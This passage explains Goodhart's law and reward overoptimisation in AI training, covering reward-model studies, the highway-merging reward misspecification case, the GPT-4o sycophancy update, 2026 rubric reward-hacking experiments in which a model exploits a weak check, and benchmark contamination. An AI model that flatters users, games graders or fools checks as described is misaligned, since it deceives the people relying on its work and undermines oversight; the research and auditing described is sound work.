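To see how common the fall is, Karwowski and colleagues generated many small worlds. Some were grids of up to 14 by 14 squares, in which the program could move or wait. Others were grids with a cliff along one edge, branching trees, and networks of 2 to 512 randomly connected states. For each world, they drew two sets of rewards at random and treated one as quality. They blended the two in different proportions to make ten metrics, some close to quality and some far from it. For each metric, they measured quality at many levels of optimisation pressure.

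This produced 30,400 data points. Quality rose and then fell in 19.3% of them, the figure mentioned earlier, and typically rose throughout in the rest.

The 19.3% figure depends on the mixture of worlds and metrics the researchers chose, so it isn't the chance that a real metric will fail. A study with more of the distant metrics would probably have found more falls. The researchers counted a fall of any size, so some may have been too small to matter. The data points aren't all independent, because ten metrics share each world and each metric was optimised in two ways. The experiment does show that the pattern can occur without clever cheating, since it appeared in tiny worlds with random rewards.

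Karwowski and colleagues also derive a rule for stopping optimisation before quality can fall. The rule requires an estimate of the largest possible angle between the metric and quality.

### Why large errors matter more than average ones

In the cases so far, the metric failed because it ignored something or contained a particular flaw. A metric can also fail because it is noisy, as in Manheim and Garrabrant's regressional failure, where each score is quality plus a random error. The effect of selecting harder then depends on how rare very large errors are.

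Suppose half of all candidates are good, with a quality of 1, and half are bad, with a quality of 0. A good candidate needs an error of 9 to score 10, while a bad one needs an error of 10. A score of 10 is therefore strong evidence of quality if errors of 10 are much rarer than errors of 9, and weak evidence if they are almost as common.

The table gives the odds that a candidate with a given score is good. The bell-curve errors have a standard deviation of 1, and the exponential errors average 1. The power-law errors become rarer with the fourth power of their size, so an error twice as large is 16 times rarer.

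| Score | Bell-curve errors | Exponential errors | Power-law errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 90 to 1 | 2.7 to 1 | 2.4 to 1 |
| 10 | about 13,000 to 1 | 2.7 to 1 | 1.5 to 1 |
| 100 | about 10⁴³ to 1 | 2.7 to 1 | 1.04 to 1 |

Higher scores are increasingly strong evidence of quality when the metric's errors follow a bell curve, but the evidence stops getting stronger when the errors are exponential. Power-law errors are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that very large errors are not much rarer than slightly smaller ones. An extreme score is then almost no evidence of quality, and choosing the top scorer becomes little better than choosing at random.

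El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove results of this kind for errors unrelated to quality. When quality and errors both follow bell curves, as in the earlier example of applicants' test scores, the metric's correlation with quality among the top scorers slowly approaches zero as the cutoff score rises. When quality is instead spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the errors are exponential with an average of, for example, 0.25, the average quality of candidates above the cutoff levels off at about 0.77. Raising the cutoff further then neither helps nor hurts, which they call the weak form of Goodhart's law.

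With power-law errors, average quality rises as selection gets harder, then eventually falls back to what it was before any selection, but no lower. This rise and fall is called the strong form.

These results agree with a remark by John Maxwell that Wentworth quotes. Maxwell says that if the metric is the goal plus "unrelated noise that's roughly constant in magnitude", it is still best to maximise the metric as far as possible. His conclusion depends on both conditions, but the noise may be related to quality, and heavy-tailed noise is not roughly constant in magnitude.

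Quality can also be heavy-tailed. A few start-ups, for example, are worth thousands of times more than the typical one. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that if extreme quality is more common than extreme error, the metric works better as selection gets stronger, because most of the top scorers really are exceptional.

A metric's correlation with quality is a poor guide to how selective one can be before harm begins. From the case with evenly spread quality and power-law errors, El-Mhamdi and Hoang draw a rough warning against choosing only the top 14% of candidates or fewer, which is about as selective as best-of-7, even if the overall correlation is 0.99. But in another of their examples, where quality also follows a power law, harm begins only at a selection rate of about one candidate in four million.

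El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulate an app that recommends content. Users' tastes drift towards whatever the app shows them, and the metric underestimates how strongly. They generate 100,000 versions of the app, in which the metric and users' real satisfaction have a correlation of 0.8. The version with the highest metric score has a satisfaction of 986, while the highest available satisfaction is 56,539. They caution that such a simple model is not compelling evidence about real apps.

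### Errors that depend on quality

Selection can leave quality below its starting level if the metric makes larger errors on bad candidates than on good ones. This may happen when a marker knows what a right answer looks like but has no consistent way of scoring nonsense. The marker gives most nonsense a low score but occasionally gives a piece an extremely high one.

Yano and colleagues work out this case for right and wrong answers whose scores both follow bell curves. If right answers have the higher average but wrong answers have the wider spread, best-of-n first helps and then hurts. The best wrong score catches up with the best right score at roughly

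n* = exp( (difference in averages)² / (2 × (difference in spreads)²) )

Suppose right answers average 60 with a standard deviation of 10, and wrong answers average 50 with a standard deviation of 15. The formula gives an n* of e², or about 7 candidates. If the wrong answers have a standard deviation of 12.5 instead, n* is e⁸, or about 3,000. Halving the difference in spread multiplies n* by about 400. Yano and colleagues note that n* gives only the rough scale at which wrong answers take over, not the exact peak.

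More generally, Gui and colleagues prove that if errors follow a bell curve and have the widest spread at one level of quality, extreme selection leads to that level. If that level is below average, the result is worse than choosing at random. In one simulation where quality fell, the metric still ranked pairs of candidates correctly up to 83% of the time. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law (2025)* constructs a worse case, in which large errors occur mainly when quality is low, so maximising the metric drives quality to its minimum. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that if quality has no lower limit, some kinds of error can make average quality fall without end, even if the errors average zero and have the same standard deviation at every level of quality.

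### What a rising curve can't rule out

These results describe what happens eventually, which may take more candidates than a developer would ever use. Gui and colleagues simulated up to 512 candidates, with error tails of different weights. With the heaviest tails, quality clearly fell at every correlation they tried, though higher correlations delayed and softened the fall. With the lightest of the heavy tails, quality was still rising at 512 candidates, although their theorem shows that it must eventually return to its starting level.

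Tests with small n are a poor guide to larger n, because they rarely include candidates from the top of the metric's range. Suppose two metrics differ only in the quality of their top 0.1% of candidates. Their expected quality can differ by at most 1% of the possible range with ten candidates, but by up to 63% with a thousand. A developer who has found quality rising up to ten candidates has little evidence about what would happen at a thousand. Gui and colleagues found such failures rarely, and only in code generation, in public data on language models' answers, but those data had only 32 answers to each question.

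## AI training rewards and public AI benchmarks

Nobody has a formula for helpfulness, so AI developers often train a second model, called a *reward model*, to recognise helpful answers. People compare pairs of answers and mark the better one, and the reward model learns to predict their choices. The developer then uses its scores as the metric when training the model that writes the answers. OpenAI describes this as a substitute for having people check every answer carefully, which would cost too much.

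### Training on predicted preferences

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, used this method to train models to summarise Reddit posts. They hired people to read a post and choose the better of two summaries. Their reward model gives each summary a score, and the difference between two scores gives the predicted chance that a person would prefer the first:

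chance = 1 / (1 + e^−(first score − second score))

Equal scores give each option a 50% probability of being chosen, and a lead of 2 points gives the higher-scoring option 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to assign higher probabilities to the choices people made. Stiennon and colleagues released about 65,000 of these comparisons.

They then used reinforcement learning to train a language model to write summaries that score highly. People preferred its summaries to those by the people who wrote the posts 61% of the time. For a model ten times larger that had only learned to imitate human summaries, the figure was 43%. Some of the improvement came from longer summaries, but after an adjustment for length, people still preferred the summaries of the largest model trained on feedback about 65% of the time.

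The training included a penalty for moving too far from the original model's writing, as measured by KL divergence. To see what less restraint would do, Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of models with different penalties against an earlier version of the reward model. People liked the summaries more after light optimisation but less as it got heavier, and eventually the reward model's predictions ran opposite to people's preferences.

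The reward model favored longer summaries more than people did, a bias that training could exploit. When people had improved a summary by making it shorter, other people preferred the new version 76.4% of the time, but the largest reward model preferred it only 62.6% of the time. Stiennon and colleagues don't claim that this bias caused the fall.

ROUGE, an older metric, measures how many words and phrases a summary shares with one written by a person. When Stiennon and colleagues used best-of-n to pick summaries by ROUGE, quality peaked sooner and much lower than with their reward models. ROUGE matched people's choices about 57% of the time on summaries from the imitation models, but only about 50% of the time, the rate expected by chance, on the better summaries from the model trained on feedback.

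### Fitting a curve to the rise and fall

Asking people to judge summaries at every level of optimisation is expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the people with another reward model, called the gold model, which had 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns). They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those labels. They then optimised a language model's answers against each smaller reward model and used the gold model to measure quality.

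A simple curve fitted the gold score for each method. Both curves use d, the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, and two constants, α and β, which depend on the reward model. The gold score is 0 before optimisation.

| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Gold score | d(α − βd) | d(α − β ln d) |
| Distance d at the peak | α/(2β) | e^(α/β − 1) |
| Gold score at the peak | α²/(4β) | β × e^(α/β − 1) |
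| Distance at which the gain is gone | α/β | e^(α/β) |

Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/(2β). For reinforcement learning the slope is α − β ln d − β, which is zero when ln d = α/β − 1. The value α/(2β) is the distance at which the best-of-n score is highest, though a figure caption in the paper gives it as the highest score itself.

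Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.25 for best-of-n. The gold score then peaks at 1 when d is 2, which means a KL divergence of 4, or about 150 candidates. For reinforcement learning with an α of 1 and a β of 0.5, the gold score peaks at 1.36 when d is 2.7 and the KL divergence is 7.4. If a better reward model halves β in both cases, the peak moves from a d of 2 to 4 for best-of-n and from 2.7 to 20 for reinforcement learning. A developer who misjudges β slightly can therefore be far off in predicting when training will start to do harm.

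Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 candidates, and it then accurately predicted results for up to 60,000. Their reinforcement learning formula can't be right very close to the start of training, because its slope becomes infinite there. They couldn't find a satisfactory formula for the metric itself, the reward model's score, so a developer who sees only that score can't easily work back to the gold score.

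Gao and colleagues relate α to what Manheim and Garrabrant call regressional failure, and β mostly to extremal failure, which occurs as the answers become unlike those the reward model learned from. For example, if longer answers were better throughout its training data, the reward model might keep giving higher scores for length when extra length no longer helps. Independent bell-curve noise alone could not have caused the fall.

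### Larger reward models and more data

Larger reward models led to higher peaks and less overoptimisation. More comparisons also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 were barely better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons improved the results substantially, whereas training on the same comparisons four times made no difference.

Making the answering model larger had less effect on overoptimisation. A model with 6 billion parameters gave better answers before training than one with 1.2 billion and improved less during it, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Gao and colleagues tested only these two sizes.

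In Gao and colleagues' experiments, adding a penalty on KL divergence, like the one Stiennon and colleagues used, did not change the gold score at any given KL divergence, so it had the same effect as stopping training early. They warn that this finding may depend on their training settings.

OpenAI reports that in settings such as summarisation, reinforcement learning could typically reach a KL divergence of about 10 before quality began to fall. Best-of-n would need about 60,000 candidates to reach the same divergence. But Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n for the same gain, so a safe limit for one method can't be applied to the other.

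The gold model also makes mistakes that a person wouldn't. One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With ten candidates, the selected answer was "A sponge", which the gold model scored at 0.48. With a hundred, it was a tornado, at −0.34. With 30,000, it was a pothole, at 0.55, higher than the sponge. The smooth curves average over many prompts and show how far the answers moved from what the gold model scores highly, which is only a rough guide to what people prefer. If people and the gold model share a weakness, such as rating confident answers too highly, the experiment won't detect it.

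### What later work confirmed or changed

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters. They trained reward models of up to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and selected from up to 8,192 candidates for each prompt. Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule for the effect of data. Aouad and colleagues propose that the highest achievable gain is approximately

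a + b√(ln M)

where M is the number of comparisons and a and b are constants. Returns diminish quickly under this rule. About half of the improvement from going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 arrives by about 10,000.

The rule comes from a simple model in which each possible answer's quality is a random draw from a bell curve. The gain is limited by how far the developer lets the answers move and by how much the comparisons reveal about which answers are good. The useful amount of movement, measured by KL divergence, grows in proportion to ln M. In this model, ten times as many comparisons justify at most about 2.3 more units of KL divergence.

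For the smallest reward model trained on clean labels, the formula accounted for 99.2% of the variation in the peaks (R² = 0.992). But a + b ln M fitted almost as well, at 0.990, and slightly better when the labels were noisy. The two rules therefore can't be told apart from that reward model's data, though the square root fitted better for the larger models when their labels were clean. Aouad and colleagues also tested an idealised form of training that reweights existing answers. They have not yet tested human preferences or a model that changes through training.

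Earlier work found the same rise and fall even in methods that train directly on people's choices, without a separate reward model. Other work showed that combining several reward models can soften the fall.

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) covers reward models that write their judgements as text. Increasing the reward model's size improved training results, even when it was already larger than the model being trained. But accuracy on ordinary test comparisons did not by itself predict how useful a reward model would be. Versions that reasoned before judging were more accurate on those tests, yet usually produced worse training results than versions that gave only a verdict. Some half-trained reward models also worked better than finished ones. Choosing the reward model with the best test score may therefore not produce the best training results.

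### Sudden drops with more capable systems

A smooth curve gives some warning, because gains slow before they turn into losses. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, looked for cases without this warning. They trained programs on nine flawed rewards in four simulations, covering traffic, a COVID outbreak, diabetes treatment and a video game. They made the programs more capable mainly by using larger neural networks. As capability rose, true reward dropped in five of the nine cases, suddenly in four of them.

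In one simulation, an AI program controlled some of the cars joining a busy highway. The designers wanted short journeys but rewarded high average speed. Smaller networks learned to merge while slowing the other cars only slightly, but larger ones stopped on the ramp and never merged.

An invented example shows why this raised the metric. Suppose 19 cars are on the highway and one is waiting to join. If it merges, all 20 travel at 27 metres a second. If it stays put, the others travel at 30, and the average speed rises to 19 × 30/20 = 28.5. Over 2,700 metres, every car takes 100 seconds if the last one merges. Blocking the ramp cuts 19 of the journeys to 90 seconds, but if the last car takes ten minutes, the average journey time rises to about 116 seconds.

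Extrapolating from the smaller networks would miss this drop, because their results show only what happens as a program gets better at merging. When a larger network finds a strategy that none of the smaller ones use, the metric jumps and true reward falls.

Pan and colleagues usually found a strong positive correlation between the metric and true reward, even in trained programs that were gaming the metric. Only the highway example, one of four they examined, had a negative correlation.

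Some of the true rewards that Pan and colleagues used are open to dispute. In their diabetes simulation, the metric was the patient's health risk, while the true reward also counted the cost of insulin and hospital visits. Larger networks reduced the risk but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues counted this as a loss for a patient who can't afford the insulin, but a patient with good insurance might call it an improvement.

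In the video game, larger networks rewarded for staying alive while shooting as little as possible also tended to get higher actual scores, because they piloted better and passed more checkpoints. Greater capability is therefore dangerous only when it lets a network score higher by gaming the particular metric.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the usual model in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The updated model was noticeably sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI explained how this happened in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

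OpenAI had added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. These ratings are useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but people sometimes reward an answer for agreeing with them. OpenAI believed that this and other changes, each of which had looked useful alone, had together weakened the main reward signal that had limited sycophancy.

Before release, the model did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it in a live comparison seemed to like it. Some expert testers, however, felt that its behaviour was slightly off. None of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy, so the company had to weigh the testers' impression against favourable test and user results. It released the update and later called this the wrong decision.

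On the night of Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the worst behaviour. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

The live comparison was a weak check on the new reward because both depended on whether users liked an answer in the moment. If users enjoy flattery, it raises both scores. Feedback from OpenAI's expert testers was closer to an independent measure, but it was vague and not quantified.

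This is the company's own account, and it doesn't plot quality over the course of training, so it can't show whether the thumbs-up reward helped at first or how much less of it would have been safe.

### Metric and quality tracked together in 2026

Several experiments from 2026 track both the metric and real quality during training. In many of them, a language model grades each answer against a *rubric*, a checklist of things a good answer should contain.

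Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model to answer medical and science questions. They compared a weak grader, which agreed with a panel of three stronger models on 76–82% of judgements, with a stronger grader that agreed on 92%. At regular intervals, they measured the share of checklist items newly credited to the model that the whole panel rejected. Under the weak grader, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. Under the stronger grader, it stayed between 15% and 28%.

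The graders mistakenly gave credit when an answer met only half of a requirement, implied something it should have stated, or merely mentioned the right topic. The stronger grader made the same kinds of mistake, but about a seventh as many.

On HealthBench, a separate medical test, the model trained with the weak grader peaked and then declined, while the one trained with the stronger grader kept improving. But HealthBench, like the training, scores answers against written criteria. When Mahmoud and colleagues asked strong judges to compare answers without a checklist, the judges preferred the original model to the one trained with the stronger grader. The training had made answers more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant, and a better grader can't correct for qualities that the checklist leaves out.

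*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) avoided the need for a judge. The model had to explain why a set of access rules would allow or block a request, by citing features such as the user's role. There were 124,416 possible requests, few enough for a computer to check them all and calculate exactly which features mattered. One flawed grader checked only whether the cited features were enough to settle the decision. Extra features never lowered the score, so the model learned to cite far too many, in one case eight when three were relevant.

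Another grader scored only whether the model's "allow" or "block" answer was correct. The model was already right almost every time, so nearly every answer got full marks and it learned nothing from 137 of the 150 training steps. A different grader did not distinguish some related features, but it still usually ranked better explanations higher, and training with it worked about as well as training with the exact score.

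*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) used two checks on a model's solutions and rewarded the model only for passing the weaker one. The model eventually found an exploit that made the weaker check accept a wrong output. Quality had begun to fall before overt cheating took over, as the model produced more solutions that passed the weaker check but only partly met the stricter one. The model's written reasoning at first described the exploit as correct, and later described the output as failing the task but able to pass the check.

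*Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports a similar fall on research questions, measured by a judge not used in training. The paper cautions that the judge's errors might change as the answers change.

| Experiment | Metric at the end | Second reading of quality |
|---|---|---|
| Mahmoud and colleagues, weak grader | Still rising | HealthBench score peaked at step 200 and had lost 25% of its gain by step 450 |
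| Mahmoud and colleagues, stronger grader | Still rising | HealthBench score still rising at the end |
| *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* | 86% passed | Peaked at 49% near step 100, then fell to 12% |
| *Rubric Dropout*, research questions | Not compared here | Fell 22 points from its peak |
| Arunkumar and colleagues, "enough features" grader | 0.940 | Fell from 0.731 to 0.667 |
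| Arunkumar and colleagues, "allow or block" grader | 1.000 | 0.731 to 0.714, within the margin of error |

Arunkumar and colleagues repeated their test of the "enough features" grader in ten further runs with different models and settings. The grader produced worse explanations than the exact score in all ten runs, and in seven the difference was larger than two standard errors. The size of the difference varied too much to predict, and five attempts to explain the variation failed.

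The starting model doesn't determine when gaming begins. *SimHack* (2026) found that the same model can start gaming at very different times under different training settings, and that a model that games more at first doesn't necessarily adopt the exploit sooner. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that timing also varied widely with the grader's bias. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a model that raised its score on legal questions by sounding expert without committing to an answer.

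A flawed reward can be harmful for one model and safe for another, because some models never find the exploit. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), only two of eight standard models learned to game a flawed reward. Some of the others learned to do so within 100 training steps after researchers first trained them on examples that included cheating, but one still did not.

### SWE-bench Verified

A reward model is usually private to the company that trains with it. A *benchmark* is a public set of test problems, and developers compete to report the highest score. They can raise their scores by building a better model or by training on the test problems, either deliberately or accidentally because the answers are on the web.

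SWE-bench, which Jimenez, Yang and colleagues introduced in 2023, contains 2,294 real problems from 12 open-source Python projects. A model receives a description of a bug or a missing feature and must change the code so that the project's tests pass. The best model in the original paper solved about 2% of the problems.

Some SWE-bench problems were unfair because the description was too vague or the tests rejected good solutions. In August 2024, OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems that professional developers had screened. GPT-4o solved 33% of them, and by late 2025 the best models solved about 81%.

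Much of that rise was probably real improvement. The original fixes were already public in 2023, when models still solved almost nothing, so access to the answers can't have been enough to produce high scores. But newer models may also memorize more of their training data, and the scores don't show how much of the rise came from memorization.

In February 2026, OpenAI audited 138 problems that its models often failed, which made up 27.6% of the benchmark. It found that at least 59.4% of these had flawed tests that reject correct solutions. Some tests required a function name that the problem description never mentioned, and others checked for features that nobody had asked for. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training and could reproduce details of the original fixes. It stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended a newer one, SWE-bench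 Pro, but retracted that recommendation in July 2026.

About 82 problems in the audit were flawed, or 16% of the whole set. A model that solved every other problem but failed all of these would score about 84%, not far above the best scores at the time. A model that has memorized the original fix has an advantage on these problems because it can supply the function name that the test requires. Near the top of the range, a higher score may therefore reflect better recall of the original fixes.

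OpenAI competes on the benchmark it was judging, so it had an interest in the outcome. The audit covered problems chosen because models failed them, so the 59.4% figure can't be applied to the whole benchmark.

### The dispute over Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena ranks models by public vote. Visitors ask a question, see answers from two unnamed models and choose the one they prefer. New questions arrive all the time, so developers can't memorise the test.

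*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) argued that large developers had other advantages. They could test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best result. The study found that Meta tested 27 private versions before releasing Llama 4. Large developers also received much more of the voting data. In one experiment, training on Arena data more than doubled a model's win rate on ArenaHard, a related test.

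The Arena's operators disputed several of the figures. They said that their policy on private testing was public and open to every developer, and that testing several versions helps developers find the one people like best. They also said that ArenaHard is a fixed set of questions graded by an AI, so a gain on it doesn't show that the model would rise in the public vote.

Both sides are partly right about private testing. Suppose a developer submits 27 equally good versions and reports the best score. By luck alone, that score will on average be about two standard errors too high, or 10 rating points if the standard error is 5. Fresh votes after release will remove this advantage. But if the versions really differ, the winner will keep its lead because voters prefer it.

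Whether that lead means higher quality depends on what voters reward. Meta's high-ranking entry was an experimental version of Llama 4 tuned for conversation, and the version Meta released to the public ranked much lower. The experimental version might have suited someone who wanted a pleasant chat partner, but its rank would have been little help to someone choosing a model to write software.

### ImageNet on fresh photographs

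Years of competition don't always ruin a benchmark. ImageNet tests whether a program can name the main object in a photograph, and by 2019 researchers had tuned their methods against the same test images for most of a decade. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues collected new photographs, following the original procedure as closely as they could, and tested existing programs on them.

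Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on the new images, but the programs stayed in nearly the same order. A program that scored one point higher than another on the old images typically scored slightly more than one point higher on the new ones. If researchers had been fitting their programs to quirks of the old test, the newest and most heavily tuned programs should have lost the most. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were probably a little harder.

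The ImageNet result shows that a lower score on a fresh test isn't enough to prove that past gains were false. It doesn't show that gains on a contaminated benchmark are real, because the ImageNet researchers chose between methods by their overall scores and did not normally train their programs on the test images. Training a language model on the answer to a coding problem can raise its score much more directly.

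### A bad test or a worse model

Models can keep improving after a benchmark stops measuring their ability accurately, though people sometimes conclude that they have stalled or become worse. Suppose a model has memorized the answers to 30% of the problems and can solve 60% of the rest. It scores 30 + 0.6 × 70 = 72%. Its successor has memorized half the answers and can solve 65% of the rest, so it scores 82.5%. The score has risen by 10.5 points, but the share of unmemorized problems the model can solve has risen by only 5. If the developer then removes the test problems from the training data, a third model that can solve 68% of problems will score 68%, the lowest of the three scores, even though it is the most able model.

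Broken tests can also hide progress. If a test rejects every correct solution that uses a different function name from the one it checks for, a model can get better at the work without its score rising.

To show that a model's real quality has fallen, a developer has to test the earlier and later versions on the same new problems, using tests that accept any correct solution, and find that the later version does worse. Even then, the later version may still be able to solve the problems. The coding model that learned to fool the weaker check might still have been able to write genuine solutions, but fooling the check was easier and training rewarded it.

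## Measuring quality independently of the metric

The metric rises both before and after the turning point, so its value doesn't indicate whether quality is still improving. In the earlier example with 1% exploits, a developer who saw only the metric would have kept adding candidates long after quality started to fall.

The metric's owner also can't tell from the speed of the rise whether quality is improving. A metric can jump because somebody has found a trick or a better method. Its rise can slow because honest work is getting harder, as happened to the website owner before any gaming began. To tell these cases apart, the metric's owner needs an *independent measure*, a second measurement of quality that nobody is rewarded for and that is hidden from whoever is optimising the metric.

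### What makes a measure independent

A company might use an AI system to answer customers' emails. It trains the system on the ratings customers give the replies, but it wants the replies to solve the customers' problems.

An independent measure has to measure something close to that goal. A count of spelling mistakes is independent of the ratings, but a correctly spelled reply can still be useless. The share of customers who write again about the same problem is closer, though customers who give up also stop writing. Checking whether a promised refund arrived is closer still.

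The measure also must not affect anyone's reward. If the support manager's bonus depends on customers not writing again, the manager can earn it by making the email address harder to find.

Hiding the audit from the optimiser is easy to get wrong. Staff shouldn't know which replies will be audited, and the results shouldn't be used to train the system. Even then, engineers who try twenty versions of the system and keep the one with the best audit result are optimising for the audit.

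Finally, the measure should make different errors from the metric. A rough measure that does so can be more useful than a precise one that shares the metric's errors. If customers rate flattering replies too highly, a panel of other customers will probably do the same, and its agreement with the ratings will look like confirmation. The live comparison that OpenAI ran before the GPT-4o update had this weakness. An accountant who checks whether the company owes each refund will also make mistakes, but flattery is unlikely to cause them.

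*Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes a case from Microsoft where recorded clicks rose after engineers added code that ran whenever a user clicked on a search result. The code made the site slightly slower, which normally discourages users, so the rise was surprising. The site recorded a click when the user's browser sent it a short message, but Chrome, Firefox and Safari often cancelled the message as the user left the page. The delay gave more messages time to arrive. Internet Explorer sent the message either way, so a rise in clicks that appears only in the other browsers is probably a counting error.

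### Blind ratings of a random sample

The most direct independent measure is the opinion of people who know the work. The company could draw replies at random from before and after a change, mix them together, remove the dates and version names, and ask experienced staff to rate each reply. Random selection stops anyone from picking the replies they remember, and hiding the version stops raters from favouring the new version because they hope it works.

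Expert ratings are expensive because 300 replies, at five minutes each, take 25 hours. Raters can also miss problems that aren't apparent from the reply itself, such as a confident statement about a policy that changed last month. Their standards may drift over a year, which the company can check by slipping in some replies they have rated before.

Search companies do this on a large scale. Google (2008) explained that it can never measure anything close to all the queries it will get, since many millions each day are new to it, so it relies on samples. Google's *Search Quality Rater Guidelines* (2023), an overview of the process, describes about 16,000 raters who work for outside companies and must pass a test on the guidelines. To evaluate a possible ranking change, Google draws a sample of perhaps a few hundred searches. In one kind of task, raters see the results with and without the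 change, side by side, and say which they prefer and why. They also rate how well each page achieves its purpose and how well it meets the need behind the search.

According to Google's *Improving Search with rigorous testing*, the company ran 719,326 search quality tests and 124,942 side-by-side experiments with raters in 2023. It also ran 16,871 live experiments, which usually start by showing a change to 0.1% of users. It launched 4,781 changes that year.

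The raters are a fairly good check on site owners, who can't see the ratings and don't pay the raters. They are less reliable when they have to guess what a stranger wanted from two or three words. The conditions of the comparison also matter. In slides from its antitrust case against Google, the Department of Justice (2023) argued that comparing Google with Bing, Microsoft's search engine, on mobile results understated Bing's quality. The slides quoted a 2020 document that called the two comparable on desktop computers. The department was trying to win a case, but in any audit, a sample taken under one set of conditions may not represent others.

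### Fresh data and overfitting

In machine learning, a standard independent measure is a program's performance on data that the developer keeps out of training. It protects against *overfitting*, where a program fits its training examples so closely that it gets worse at new ones.

A gardener measures a seedling once a week for four weeks and gets 11, 11, 15 and 15 centimetres. The plant's true height rises steadily from 10 to 16 centimetres, but each measurement is off by one centimetre. The gardener wants a formula that predicts the height in the fifth week, when the plant will be 18 centimetres tall, and judges each formula by how closely it fits the four measurements.

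| Formula | Average miss on the four known weeks | Prediction for week five | Miss on week five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same height every week | 2 cm | 13 cm | 5 cm |
| Straight line | 0.8 cm | 17 cm | 1 cm |
| Cubic curve through every point | 0 cm | 3 cm | 15 cm |

The metric is how well the formula fits the known weeks, and it improves with every step. The prediction improves at first because a straight line captures the plant's growth. It then becomes absurd because the cubic curve also fits the measurement errors, and predicts that the plant will shrink from 15 centimetres to 3 in a week. The difference between a good fit and a good prediction shows only when the predictions are compared with the measurement from week five. A perfect fit doesn't prove that a formula is bad, since some very large AI models fit their training data almost exactly and still do well on new examples. A developer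 has to check how the formula does on new examples.

Developers test a program on held-out data at intervals during training. When its score on the training data keeps improving but its score on the held-out data starts to fall, the program has begun to overfit.

Holding out data is easy when there is plenty of it, but it protects only against fitting particular examples too closely. If the email company holds out 1,000 customers' emails and scores the replies with the same reward model used in training, a flattering reply will score too highly on those emails as well. The company needs both emails that weren't used in training and a different way of judging the replies. Held-out emails can also be less independent of the training emails than they appear, for example if both came from the same customers.

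### Second tests and stronger judges

Some organisations can give a parallel test with nothing at stake, as the United States does with its national school tests. This takes time and requires writing a second test. Part of any gap between the two scores may come from differences in how hard people try and what the tests cover, as with the school tests. A change in the gap is more informative if those differences have stayed the same.

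AI developers can also use a stronger automated judge, such as a larger model or one that gets more time and can look up the customer's order. It costs more per answer than the reward model but much less than an expert, so it can mark thousands of answers. The gold reward models described earlier served this purpose in experiments. The usual failure is that the judge has the same biases as the reward model, particularly if both were trained on similar data. To check for this, the company can have experts mark a few hundred of the same answers, including those with the highest metric scores, where exploits are more likely, and see where the experts disagree with the judge. It should also use the same version of the judge throughout, or mark the old answers again with the new version, because a change of judge can look like a change in quality.

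### When worse search results raised revenue

What users do later is often the most convincing evidence of an online service's quality. Companies usually evaluate changes with an *A/B test*, in which they randomly split users between two versions and compare the results over a week or two. This can be long enough for a change to raise revenue but too short for annoyed users to leave.

Kohavi and colleagues describe an experiment in which a bug made Bing show some users very poor results. Two of the main long-term goals of Bing's executives were its share of all searches and its revenue per search. Queries per user rose by more than 10% and revenue per user by more than 30%. People had to search again because the first results were bad, and they clicked on more advertisements because these were now more useful by comparison. Kohavi and colleagues point out that using these numbers as a guide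 would mean making Bing's results worse on purpose.

They explain the problem by splitting the number of queries into three parts:

queries per month = users per month × sessions per user × queries per session

A session starts with a query and ends after 30 minutes without activity. Suppose 1,000 users each have 10 sessions a month, with 2 queries per session, for a total of 20,000 queries. If bad results raise the average to 2.2 queries per session, the total rises to 22,000. If the same users later come back only 9 times a month, the total falls to 19,800, below the original 20,000.

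The experimenter decides how many users take part, so the change being tested can't affect that number. Queries per session are ambiguous, because a fall can mean that people found their answer quickly or that they gave up. Kohavi and colleagues therefore recommend watching sessions per user, reasoning that satisfied people return more often.

However, they give no figure for sessions per user in the experiment with the bug. They could tell that the rise in queries and revenue was misleading because they knew the results were poor. Another bug that gave people a very bad experience provides some support for looking at later behaviour, because three months after it ended, the affected users had still not fully returned to their earlier levels.

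Sessions per user is also hard to measure precisely. Most estimates get more precise as an experiment runs longer, but this one hardly does, because the differences between users grow as their visits add up. A company that wants a more precise estimate needs to include more users in the test each day.

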